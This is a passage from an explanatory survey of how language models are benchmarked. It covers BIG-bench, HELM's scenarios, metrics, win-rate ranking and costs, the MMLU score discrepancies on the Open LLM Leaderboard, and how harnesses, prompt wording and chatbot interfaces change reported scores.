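Scores also depend on whether the software can find the answer in a model's reply. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) ran five open models on BBEH. Llama-3.3 70B got 20.3% right and GPT-OSS 20B got 19.1%, but the software could not extract an answer from 58.3% of GPT-OSS's replies, against 4.3% of Llama's. Among replies with a readable answer, GPT-OSS was right about 46% of the time and Llama about 21%. The 46% probably overstates GPT-OSS's ability, because those may have been the easier questions for it, but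 the similar overall scores are weak evidence of which model reasons better. A typical GPT-OSS reply was also about nine times as long, which makes the model more expensive to test.

Google DeepMind's web page *Gemma 4 31B* reports the newest high score, 74.4%, for the open model of that name, released in 2026. The older Gemma 3 27B, tested without extended reasoning, got 19.3%. These appear to be ordinary means, so the fair comparison is with 54.2%. Gemma 4's pre-training data stops in January 2025, a month before BBEH came out, so the model is less likely to have simply memorised the questions. It is small enough to run on a workstation, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher. Few developers report BBEH scores. LLM Stats' score tracker, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, lists nine models for BBEH and 214 for GPQA, a set of science questions written by experts.

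### Breadth without a plan

The open call gave the organisers far more variety than one laboratory could easily have produced, and volunteers did much of the work, but quality was uneven. Ye and colleagues kept only 134 of the 204 tasks, dropping those that had fewer than 100 examples or on which every model scored zero, among others. *Quantifying construct validity* states that human experts assessed every task, but some tasks were left out of BBH because they had no human scores. The suite's 39 preferred metrics also make it hard to say what an average over all the tasks means.

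BIG-bench's tasks reflect what researchers found interesting, and Ye and colleagues caution that people may ask models for quite different things. Nobody had decided in advance what the collection should cover. Liang and colleagues criticised earlier suites for this lack of planning and began HELM with a list of possible uses, so that readers could see what HELM left out.

Choosing only the hardest tasks did not fix this. Ye and colleagues tested how well results on a subset could predict a new model's scores on the rest of BIG-bench. BBH, which they count as 24 subtasks, predicted these scores no better than 16 subtasks chosen at random or a set of eight they found by trying 5,000 random combinations. Predictions from BBH ranked a small BIG-G model above a GPT-3 model that had done better on the full suite. BBH was a reasonable selection for its intended purpose of finding what models could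 not yet do, but a small, more varied set of tasks would be better for estimating general performance.

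## HELM, one test plan for thirty models (2022)

BIG-bench's organisers asked other researchers what to test. The HELM team, at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, instead began by listing for itself the things people might use a language model for and the qualities they might want in one, and then looked for tests. It published its first results in November 2022, covering 30 models from 12 organisations. In *Language Models are Changing AI*, the post that announced HELM, Bommasani, Liang and Lee wanted it to be "a map for the world of language models".

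### Choosing what to test

In HELM, a scenario is a use to be tested, defined by a task, a domain and a language. The domain covers the kind of text, who wrote it and when. One example from Liang and colleagues is answering questions about clinical notes that doctors write today, in English. Combining twenty tasks, ten kinds of text, five groups of writers, three periods and ten languages would make 30,000 scenarios.

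The team drew its list of tasks from the subject areas of a large 2022 conference on language processing. It removed those that didn't suit English text-only models, such as translation and image captioning, and kept the ones that users deal with directly. That left answering questions, finding relevant documents, summarising, judging whether a review is favourable and detecting toxic comments. The team added a sixth category for other kinds of text classification, such as assigning a bank customer's query to one of 77 types.

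HELM then used existing datasets to represent these tasks, which gave 16 core scenarios. Nine of them are question-answering tests, including MMLU, BoolQ and HellaSwag, so question answering makes up more than half of any ranking that weights the scenarios equally. The team did not try to test every task in every domain. For example, both summarising scenarios use news articles, and a model that summarises news well may do badly on medical records.

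For the second list, the team collected 32 desirable properties from the calls for papers of AI conferences. It kept the seven that a tester can measure just by sending prompts to a model and reading its output: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It left out privacy, security and accountability, although an auditor would want to examine all three. HELM's metrics therefore show roughly how many of the desirable properties an outsider with ordinary access can check.

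Liang and colleagues devote a section of their paper to what HELM lacks. The first version was only in English and had no clinical, financial or educational text. It left out newer uses such as writing advertisements, and did not measure what it is like for a person to work with a model. The team could not get access to several strong models that Google and DeepMind had described, including PaLM and Chinchilla. Besides its core scenarios, HELM had 26 targeted scenarios for particular skills and risks, such as reasoning, disinformation and the copying of copyrighted text. Its software could also run the BIG-bench tasks.

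### The seven metrics

| Metric | What HELM measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of correct answers, or overlap with a reference text when the model writes freely |
| Calibration | Gap between the probabilities a model gives its answers and how often they are right |
| Robustness | Accuracy when the model must also cope with typos and similar harmless changes |
| Fairness | Accuracy when the model must also cope with changes of dialect, gender or race; accuracy for separate groups where the data allows |
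| Bias | How unevenly the model's own text mentions different groups or links them to stereotypes |
| Toxicity | Share of completions that an automatic detector labels toxic |
| Efficiency | Time taken to answer, plus the energy and carbon emissions of training where known |

To measure calibration, the software sorts the answers by probability, divides them into groups and compares each group's average probability with its accuracy. The paper illustrates the method with eight answers.

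| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Correct? | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The four answers on the left have an average probability of 0.15, but half are correct, so the gap is 0.35. The four on the right average 0.85 and three are correct, a gap of 0.10. The expected calibration error weights each gap by the group's share of the answers:

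ECE = (4/8 × 0.35) + (4/8 × 0.10) = 0.225

HELM uses ten groups of equal size instead of two. A low error does not make a model useful. On a four-option test, a model that guessed at random and gave every answer a probability of 25% would have an error close to zero, so it helps to read calibration alongside accuracy. The software also reports accuracy on the tenth of the questions where the model gives its answers the highest probabilities, which shows whether a user could trust at least those answers.

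Robustness is a worst-case score. The software makes altered copies of a question, with misspellings, contractions or different capitalisation, and the model gets credit only if it answers every version correctly. Suppose a model gets eight of ten questions right as written and seven right with typos, but only six right both ways. Its accuracy is 80% and its robustness is 60%. Fairness is scored the same way, but the changes imitate African American English or swap words for gender and race. One altered question begins "wht is da optimal" instead of "what is the optimal". The imitation is crude, and Liang and colleagues list making such changes realistic among the problems still to solve.

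HELM ran a harder test on two scenarios, BoolQ and a set of film reviews, for which other researchers had edited some of the texts by hand so that the correct answer changed. GLM, a model from Tsinghua University, lost only 1.7 points on the film reviews when the software introduced typos and similar changes. On the hand-edited set, its score fell from 95.6% to 86.9%. Automatic typos are easy to produce, but they probably make models look more robust than they are.

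The bias and toxicity measures are simple counts. If a model's completions contain five male words and two female ones, the shares are 5/7 and 2/7, and the bias score is their average distance from an even split, about 0.21. The score ignores context, so a story about two brothers counts as biased. The toxicity detector also makes mistakes, such as labeling the phrase "son of an immigrant grocer" as toxic in the paper's example. Liang and colleagues chose this detector, the Perspective API, because other researchers had already studied its flaws.

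Sixteen scenarios and seven metrics make 112 pairs, and the team measured 98 of them. Eight of the 14 unmeasured pairs are for bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice tests, where the model writes nothing that could be biased or toxic. The other six are for calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarising scenarios. The team doubted that automatic changes to a long article would give a valid result for robustness or fairness.

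### An exam question from start to finish

One MMLU anatomy question asks which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis, and the dataset's answer is homeostasis.

Adaptation turns this into a prompt in the format Hendrycks and colleagues used for MMLU, with five solved examples before the new question. Every question in a run comes with the same five examples, because a user who has only five could not draw new ones each time. This makes the score depend more on which five are chosen, so the team repeated its tests with three different sets. The choice usually made little difference for most models, but on a test of questions about Wikipedia text, the original GPT-3 scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 out of 1 with the three sets.

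The software sends the prompt to the model and requests one token, always selecting the most probable one. In the paper's example, the model returns D with a log-probability of −0.26, or a probability of about 77%. D matches the answer key, so the answer counts as correct for accuracy, and the 77% goes into the calibration calculation. The software repeats the process with the altered versions of the question to measure robustness and fairness, and it uses the response time to measure efficiency.

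HELM averages the results after the last anatomy question. The paper gives sample figures of 0.571 for accuracy, 0.551 for robustness, 0.524 for fairness and 0.221 for calibration error. HELM's website shows such figures in tables with a row for each model and a column for each scenario. Readers who doubt a number can open the prompts and completions behind it and look for badly worded questions or wrongly marked answers. This was an advance on BIG-bench, which had made the outputs of only one model family public.

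HELM lists the options in the prompt for some multiple-choice tests, but for others, including HellaSwag, it scores each option separately, as Brown and colleagues had done with GPT-3. The choice of method can change a model's score drastically.

### Ranking by head-to-head wins

A model tested on HELM gets a grid of scores. Liang and colleagues declined to reduce it to one number, arguing that no single formula could reflect everyone's priorities. They did rank the models by win rate on each metric except efficiency. A model's win rate for accuracy is the share of one-on-one comparisons it won against the other models across all core scenarios.

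The method's advantage is that it needs no common scale. Summarising tests measure accuracy by word overlap, on which even good models score low, so averaging those scores with the percentage of correct exam answers would make little sense. But a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. The table ranks three invented models, A, B and C, and then ranks them again with a fourth, D.

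| Model | Questions | Summaries | Reviews | Toxic comments | Average | Win rate without D | Win rate with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 67.5 | 6/8 = 75% | 8/12 = 67% |
| B | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 65.0 | 5/8 = 63% | 9/12 = 75% |
| C | 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 55.0 | 1/8 = 13% | 3/12 = 25% |
| D | 50 | 40 | 65 | 65 | 55.0 | – | 4/12 = 33% |

Model A is in first place until D is added. D loses to both A and B on questions and summaries, which gives each of them two more wins. On reviews and toxic comments, D beats A but loses to B, so B gains another two wins and A gains two losses. B takes the lead even though neither model's scores have changed, whereas ranking by average score would have kept A in first place.

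HELM ranked 28 of its 30 models by accuracy, leaving out two code-writing models that took only some of the targeted tests. Adding one model to the 28 could not shift the win rates very far, but developers often release several related models at once, and eight of the 28 came from OpenAI.

The win rate also ignores margins. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 beat TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, by 38.9% to 38.5% on a test of factual questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it beat the runner-up by about 26 points. Each result counts as one win. The team used at most 1,000 questions per scenario to save money, so a gap of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their comparisons may not be statistically significant.

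### What the results showed

HELM raised the average model's coverage of the core scenarios from 17.9% to 96.0%. Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had not been tested on any of the same datasets in their original papers, and three other models had essentially no public results. Most of the remaining gaps arose because five models did not supply the probabilities that some tests need.

With this much overlap, the team could compare models that nobody had compared before. It reported 25 main findings, several of which concern differences that a single accuracy score would have hidden.

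The most accurate model was text-davinci-002, which won more than 90% of its comparisons with other models. TNLG v2, with 530 billion parameters, came second, and Anthropic's model, with only 52 billion, came third. Both text-davinci-002 and Anthropic's model had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training with human feedback to make a model follow requests. Liang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning can make up for a large difference in size. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Apart from some smaller OpenAI models, these were the only two instruction-tuned models tested, and neither company had published how it did the tuning. The two could also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as their training data.

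More accurate models generally also scored higher on robustness and fairness, partly because those two are worst-case scores, which cannot be higher than ordinary accuracy. TNLG v2 was an exception on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. It was the third most accurate model at 72.6%, but typos and similar changes reduced its score to 38.9%.

All the models were worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in White English. HELM measured this in bits per byte, where lower is better. Meta's OPT-175B, the best model on this test, scored 1.506 on the White English tweets and 2.114 on the African American English ones, about 40% higher. This is stronger evidence of unequal performance than the scores from altered spellings, because real people wrote the tweets.

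HELM also tested models on BBQ, a test of social bias in which some questions do not contain enough information to answer. Text-davinci-002 answered 89.5% of all the questions correctly, while the next best model answered 48.4%. On the questions that lacked information, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers leaned towards common social stereotypes, and text-davinci-002 showed the strongest bias.

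The relationship between accuracy and calibration varied by dataset. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag. Text-davinci-002 had the highest HellaSwag accuracy, 81.5%, but its calibration error was 0.286, so even the most accurate model's probabilities could be a poor guide to when it was right.

The team also found a fault in one of its own measures. The two summarising scenarios score a model by how closely its summary matches a reference summary in the dataset. Bommasani and colleagues report that human raters judged these references worse than the language models' summaries. Models trained to imitate the references got high automatic scores but lower human ratings. The "accuracy" column is therefore a poor guide to quality for these two scenarios, even though every model takes the same test.

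Disinformation also required human raters because no automatic measure existed. Paid workers from an online marketplace rated headlines that six models had written to support given claims about COVID-19 or climate change, such as that COVID-19 is man-made. Text-davinci-002 averaged 4.2 out of 5 for how well its headlines supported the claim. It did less well at writing messages aimed at particular groups of voters. The raters were not experts in disinformation, and experts might have found the headlines less convincing.

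### The bill

The full evaluation took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario. The models processed about 12.2 billion tokens in 17.4 million queries. An average run took about 3,500 queries because of the altered copies, the repeated runs and the tests that need a separate query for each option or document. Liang and colleagues report spending $38,001 on API charges for the commercial models and using about 19,500 hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time for the open ones.

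The price per model varied enormously, as these five commercial models show.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | API charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Jumbo (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 327 million | $10,926 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | not public | 467 million | $9,337 |
| davinci, the original GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 422 million | $8,440 |
| curie (OpenAI) | 6.7 billion | 423 million | $846 |
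| ada (OpenAI) | 350 million | 423 million | $169 |

Davinci and ada processed almost the same amount of text, but davinci cost 50 times as much because OpenAI charged 50 times as much per token for it. The cost of a fixed test therefore depends mainly on the developer's prices, which the tester cannot control.

The total of $38,001 may be slightly too low. The paper's charges for individual models add up to $43,230. The difference is exactly three times $1,743, the charge listed for each of four models from Cohere, so the total probably includes only one of them. The total also leaves out three closed models, which account for about 13% of the tokens, because their makers covered the cost. The Stanford team did not have to pay the $38,001 either, because the companies that sold access gave it free credits. An evaluator without the companies' help would have had to pay full price and could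 not have tested the closed models.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of the whole evaluation, including the open models, at roughly $100,000, an average of about $3,300 per model or $20 per run. This implies a price of about $3.20 per GPU-hour, which seems high because much of the work ran on older, cheaper cards. At $1.50 an hour, the total would be about $67,000. Either way, a university could afford to test 30 models once but would find it hard to repeat the tests for every new release. In 2022, the team left all the commercial models out of its study of how prompt changes affected scores because of the expense.

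These sums cover only computing. Bommasani and colleagues describe HELM as a year's work for a team of 50 people. They don't say how many worked on it full-time, but a few full-time salaries would have cost more than the computing. Other groups could reuse the scenarios and the software, which made the investment worth more than one set of results. Later researchers found that a small fraction of the computing would have produced nearly the same ranking.

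### From one grid to many leaderboards

The team planned to keep HELM up to date with new models and scenarios, but the first version was expensive and its grid was hard to read. HELM Lite, which Stanford released in December 2023, cut the core to ten scenarios and focused on accuracy. It added some subjects the original core lacked, including translation, law and medical exams, and still ranked models by win rate.

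HELM Capabilities followed in March 2025 with only five tests, one each for general knowledge, reasoning, following instructions, conversation and mathematics. By then many of the 2022 scenarios were too easy for the best models. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the software's documentation, lists several replacements, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; GPQA, the expert-written science questions; and WildBench, which uses requests that real users sent to chatbots.

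HELM Capabilities also replaced the win rate with an average score. A new model can no longer reverse the order of two others, and a lead of 20 points counts for more than a lead of one. But an average needs a common scale, so Stanford had to convert WildBench's ratings, which run from 1 to 10. Tests with widely spread scores also influence the average more than tests with similar scores. The average is still better for following progress over several years, because a model's score doesn't change when others are added.

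Other versions of HELM addressed gaps that Liang and colleagues had listed in 2022. MedHELM applies the original method to medicine, starting from a list of 121 tasks that clinicians helped check. Stanford CRFM also lists leaderboards for finance, languages other than English, and regulatory compliance. VHELM tests models that take in both images and text, HEIM tests models that generate images, and another version covers audio. Tests for risks such as harmful requests moved to a separate suite, HELM Safety.

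This made HELM broader and each leaderboard easier to use, but the main ranking no longer showed robustness, fairness and bias beside accuracy on the same task. That comparison had produced some of the most useful findings of 2022. Anyone who still wants it can run the original scenarios with the open software, which Stanford put into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026.

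## Why the same benchmark gave different scores (2023–2026)

In 2023, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU when tested with HELM and 48.8% when tested with the EleutherAI harness. Both tools run the same benchmark, so the scores should have been about the same. A gap of 15 points is too large to be due to chance on a test with 14,000 questions.

People noticed the low score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on the Hugging Face website. According to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, a team at the company had tried to compare published models and found it nearly impossible. Developers reported scores without code and usually chose the prompts and settings that suited their models best. The team therefore ran every model itself through the EleutherAI harness, with the same questions in the same order. It began with four benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge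 and TruthfulQA. In *Tweak preamble text*, an edit to the leaderboard's introduction, lewtun explained that anyone could submit a model whose weights were on the site.

Falcon-40B, a model from Abu Dhabi, soon topped the ranking, while LLaMA's MMLU score there was far below the one Meta had published. Analytics India Magazine reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy questioned Falcon's lead over LLaMA. Another researcher, Yao Fu, then ran MMLU with plain prompts and found that LLaMA scored higher than Falcon.

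### Three programs for one test

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that run MMLU to find the cause: HELM, the harness and the original code by Hendrycks and colleagues, which Meta had adapted. All three showed the model five solved examples, but their prompts differed slightly. The harness left out the opening line that names the subject and added the word "Choices:" before the options. HELM and the harness included the word "Question:", while the original code did not.

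The programs also determined the model's answer in different ways. In one MMLU question, about how glucose gets into a muscle cell, the correct option is "A. via protein transporters called GLUT4". The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM took the most probable next token as the answer, so a model got no mark if that token was an unrelated word, even if A was the most probable of the four letters. The harness compared the probabilities of the complete options, letter and text together, so the wording of the options affected the result.

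| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B ranked first with the harness but third with the original code and HELM. The three weakest models scored close to chance when they had to choose a letter, but gained seven to ten points over the original code when the harness scored complete options. The original code and HELM used slightly different prompts and still gave similar scores, which suggests that the scoring rule caused most of the discrepancy.

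A software bug may have added to the difference in scores. A user in the discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* wrote that the leaderboard's version of the harness tokenized text incorrectly for LLaMA, and that a later version raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average.

Contributors to the harness rewrote its MMLU task to match the original code, and Hugging Face reran the models and corrected the leaderboard. Hugging Face had doubts about the original method too. It compares only the four answer letters and ignores every other word the model might have produced, which may help weak models too much. But the change made leaderboard scores comparable with those in most papers, which probably mattered more than a slightly better scoring rule.

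### Faults that reach every model

Hugging Face kept the leaderboard on one fixed version of the harness so all its scores stayed comparable. In autumn 2023 it added three benchmarks, including the reading test DROP, and reran more than 2,000 models. The reruns took a year of GPU time, according to clefourrier (2023) in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*.

The DROP scores were wrong because the harness ended each reply at the first full stop, so an answer of 12.5 became 12. Hugging Face studied the problem on its *Open LLM Leaderboard* and reported that no model had got any decimal answer right, and that good models that wrote longer answers scored lower. The leaderboard's final list of six benchmarks does not include DROP.

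The GSM8K maths test had a similar fault. The harness ran every model under identical conditions, but it stopped replies at a colon, which unfairly lowered the ranking of models that explained their work. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, that scored zero on GSM8K but did decently on a harder maths test.

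The leaderboard used a fixed version of the harness, but the harness kept changing, so people who installed a newer version got scores that didn't match the leaderboard's. For the leaderboard's second edition, in June 2024, Hugging Face and EleutherAI spent a couple of weeks checking the tasks and model outputs by hand. They also began writing automatic tests to detect later changes in the scores.

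### Can one format be fair to every model?

Liang and colleagues had already met this problem while building HELM. They tested six models in three formats on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage. OPT-175B scored 79.1% when each ending had its own prompt and the software chose the most probable ending. It scored 54.8% when the software also adjusted for how probable each ending was by itself. When all the endings appeared together and the model had to pick a letter, it scored 30.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The other five models also did best with the first format and worst with the third. HellaSwag consists of unfinished passages, so continuing the text is the natural way to answer.

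However, on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the best format depended on the model, so a tester cannot always choose a single best format for a benchmark.

| Format for OpenBookQA | OPT-175B | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Each option in its own prompt | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Each option in its own prompt, adjusted | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| All options together | 30.9% | 69.6% |

A tester who gives both models the same format can therefore report that they are about equal or that Anthropic's is more than twice as accurate, depending on the format. If each model gets its best format, Anthropic's leads by 11 points. Prompt wording had similar effects. With one version, Anthropic's model scored 67.3% on questions about Wikipedia text, but the score of BLOOM, an open model, fell from about 60% to 8.5%. Liang and colleagues concluded that it was unclear in what sense "uniform standardization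 is fair".

Testing models under the same conditions can mean giving them the same prompt or the same opportunity to do well. HELM used simple, identical prompts to encourage developers to build models that respond to ordinary instructions. Such prompts suit a customer who will write ordinary instructions, but they are less suitable for finding out whether a model can do something dangerous, because a determined user may try many prompts. Letting each developer choose its own prompt, however, rewards whoever tries the most prompts. A reasonable compromise is to test every model with the same set of prompt formats and publish all the scores.

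Developers still chose their own evaluation methods in 2024. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM's HELM team complained that developers were reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts, citing a Google blog post about Gemini as an example. The team published its own results using one simple prompt format, along with every prompt and prediction.

### Rerunning HELM in 2026

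Using the same harness does not guarantee the same result years later. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks in *Every Eval Ever*, a paper that introduces a shared format and database for test results. They compared the score on each question with the one Stanford had published, across 42 pairs of model and benchmark.

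Batzner and colleagues could not compare results for three of the 42, all involving Entity-Matching, in which a model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product. Stanford's run and the new one each had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, but the two sets had no questions in common. HELM makes a table of product pairs and selects rows at random, using a fixed seed, a number that makes the selection repeatable. A newer version of pandas, the software library that builds the table, orders the rows differently, so the same seed now selects different pairs. Matching the results by identification number would have compared answers to unrelated questions, so Batzner and colleagues matched the text of the prompts and correct answers instead.

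Pythia's published score on a set of logic problems was zero because its recorded answers were blank. The model had written something each time, but its text began with a line break, which HELM treated as the end of the answer, discarding the rest. In the rerun, the answers were not blank and Pythia scored low but above zero. Both runs requested the same settings, but Stanford's run had apparently gone through an outside company, Together AI, while the rerun used Hugging Face's software. Reading a few of the recorded answers would have revealed the problem, but the score alone looked like a complete lack of ability.

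On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the marks agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. HELM samples five answers at random for each WikiFact question, so two runs will differ by chance. If a model has probability p of earning the mark in any one run, two runs agree when both earn it or neither does:

P(agreement) = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 4%, this gives 0.0016 + 0.9216, or about 92%. Agreement at this level therefore doesn't indicate a fault, although it doesn't rule one out. The published files contain only one of the five sampled answers, while the rerun kept all five, so the two tests differed slightly.

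Smaller disagreements remained on other benchmarks, mostly for Pythia, and the researchers could not find the cause. The model files, the tokenizer or the numerical precision could explain them, but the records are not detailed enough to tell which.

### One loss, two perplexities

Programs can report different scores for identical model output. Batzner and colleagues compared two ways of calculating perplexity from the same total loss. A widely used script averages the loss per token before taking the exponential, while the harness averages it per word.

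The table gives their results for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last column is the logarithm of the per-word figure divided by the logarithm of the per-token figure.

| Model | Per token | Per word | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 | 1.28 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 | 1.05 |

OPT's figure is about twice Llama's per token but only 40% higher per word, because Llama's tokenizer cuts the text into more pieces.

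Researchers often use perplexity to check how much a model loses when they compress it to save memory. If a compressed Llama-2-7B scored 6.0 per token, it would be slightly worse than the original, which scores 5.47. But someone who compared the 6.0 with the harness's 8.79 would conclude that compression had improved the model.

### What a shared harness removes

| Source of difference | What a shared harness removes | What it leaves |
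|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Differences in wording and examples between testers | A prompt that suits some models better than others |
| Scoring rule | Differences in how testers extract, mark and average answers | Faults in the rule, which affect every model |
| Dataset version | Different copies of the questions, if the harness fixes them | Changes in outside datasets and software libraries |
| Serving software | Differences in the settings it controls | Differences in hardware, precision and the provider's own software |
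| Randomness | Different rules for choosing tokens | Some variation between identical runs |

These benefits depend on everyone using the same harness and version. *SafetyRepro* (2026) ran one model with the same stated settings in the EleutherAI harness, HELM Lite and Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's software. The model's scores on the same benchmark differed by 22 points because each package handles unstated details differently. Complete written instructions can prevent this, as they did for the three programs that agreed closely on BIG-Bench Hard.

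For cybersecurity tests, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) identifies nine settings to standardise without changing the questions or correct answers. The benchmark's instructions don't specify a single value for some of these settings, so whoever writes the harness has to choose one. The paper's software saves the model's raw reply alongside the extracted answer and counts invalid replies. This lets other researchers tell a wrong answer from one the software failed to read.

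Randomness is the hardest source of variation to remove completely. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that repeated runs differed in whether an answer was right in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, even when the model always picked the most probable token, which in theory gives the same reply every time. Hugging Face also warned that leaderboard scores could change slightly with the number of prompts a computer processed at once.

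### How much wording matters now

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), reviews several earlier studies in which a prompt's wording or formatting had very large effects on scores. One found gaps of up to 76 points between prompts that differed only in formatting, such as spacing and capital letters. In another, the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45 points apart, and its scores varied slightly more than those of the smaller 7B version.

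Part of the variation comes from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and another model judged them, the standard deviation fell to half a point. For the four open models, the average correlation between rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a maths benchmark, ordinary software that recognised equivalent formulas gave scores about as steady as the judge's, so a second model isn't always necessary.

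An average score can stay steady while results on individual questions change. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark, and at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was right on 27% of them, and on 48% of the expert-written GPQA questions. These changes largely cancel out in the average. Sadrieh found a similar pattern in four other models, where 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from the combination of wording and example. A wording that helps with one question can hurt with another, so no single "best" prompt would fix the problem.

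These changes are more than random noise. In a further experiment, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* asked four models 402 questions, each in seven equivalent wordings, and sampled five answers per wording. Two answers to the same question disagreed more often when the wording differed than when it was the same.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions themselves. They tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with an average of 20 new versions per problem. Some versions used more polite language or replaced names, while others addressed the reader as an artist or a chef. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 93.4% of the original GSM8K problems right. It answered at least one version correctly for 99.2% of the problems, but every version for only 38.2%. The gap between these two percentages averaged 74.7 points across all models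 and benchmarks.

No single set of wordings produced the worst-case score. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get all 21 versions of a problem right only 34% of the time. The study also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, but a model that starts at 93% has little left to gain. Language models checked that the new versions kept the same answer, and the researchers did not compare those checks with human judgement. The study is good evidence that rewording a problem can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but it doesn't show that a benchmark score could easily have been 75 points different.

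Stronger models seem much less sensitive to the instructions around a question. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Each model scored about the same whether it was given no added instructions, told to act as an expert, or given a strict answer format, and every difference was statistically within two points. Scores of 97% to 99% left little room for improvement, and the experiment did not reword the questions. Even so, the choice of instructions is probably a minor source of error for models like these on ordinary multiple-choice tests.

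### Testing the API instead of the chatbot

Harnesses normally reach commercial models through an API, while most people use a website or an app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through both the API and the chatbot interface to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used nine benchmarks, repeated each question five times in new chats, and turned off memory and, where possible, web search.

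Accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API than in the chatbot. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in the chatbot on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. On the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but was slightly behind it in the chatbot. Rankings changed most where scores were close. The correlation between the API and chatbot rankings was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a harder knowledge test, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%.

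Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API. They added published copies of the hidden instructions that companies give their chatbots, but the average difference in accuracy, in either direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing how the model chose its tokens had no significant effect on accuracy. They could not confirm that the API and the chatbot used exactly the same model, so some of the gap may come from different versions. Whatever the cause, customers get the chatbot's answers, and outsiders may find it difficult to check those answers at scale because a company's terms of service can forbid automated use of its website.

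## Running a suite on fewer questions (2023–2025)

Trying several prompt formats or repeating a run makes a score more trustworthy, but it multiplies the number of questions a model has to answer. From 2023, researchers looked for ways to cut most of that computation by asking fewer questions.

The number of questions a tester needs depends on what the tester wants to know. If one model gets 80% of a benchmark right and another gets 60%, 100 random questions each are enough to show which is better. If the models score 80% and 81%, it takes about 12,000 each. A suite that gives every model the same long test uses much of its computing on comparisons whose outcome was clear early on.

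Developers also test the same model repeatedly during training. By Hugging Face's count, EleutherAI published 2,464 saved versions of its Pythia models, 154 for each of the 16 models. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that testing that many versions can cost more than training the models.

### Which parts of HELM could go

Liang and colleagues had acknowledged that they lacked consistent evidence for the reliability of HELM's measurements. Perlitz and colleagues at IBM looked for that evidence in the published results of 37 models. They asked how much the ranking would have changed if HELM's designers had chosen different but equally reasonable scenarios or questions.

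To test the choice of scenarios, they drew 16 at random from HELM's 16, allowing repeats, so some counted more than once and others were left out. They ranked the models again, measured how closely the new order matched the original, and repeated this 1,000 times. Their reliability measure is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that match. They then did the same for individual questions.

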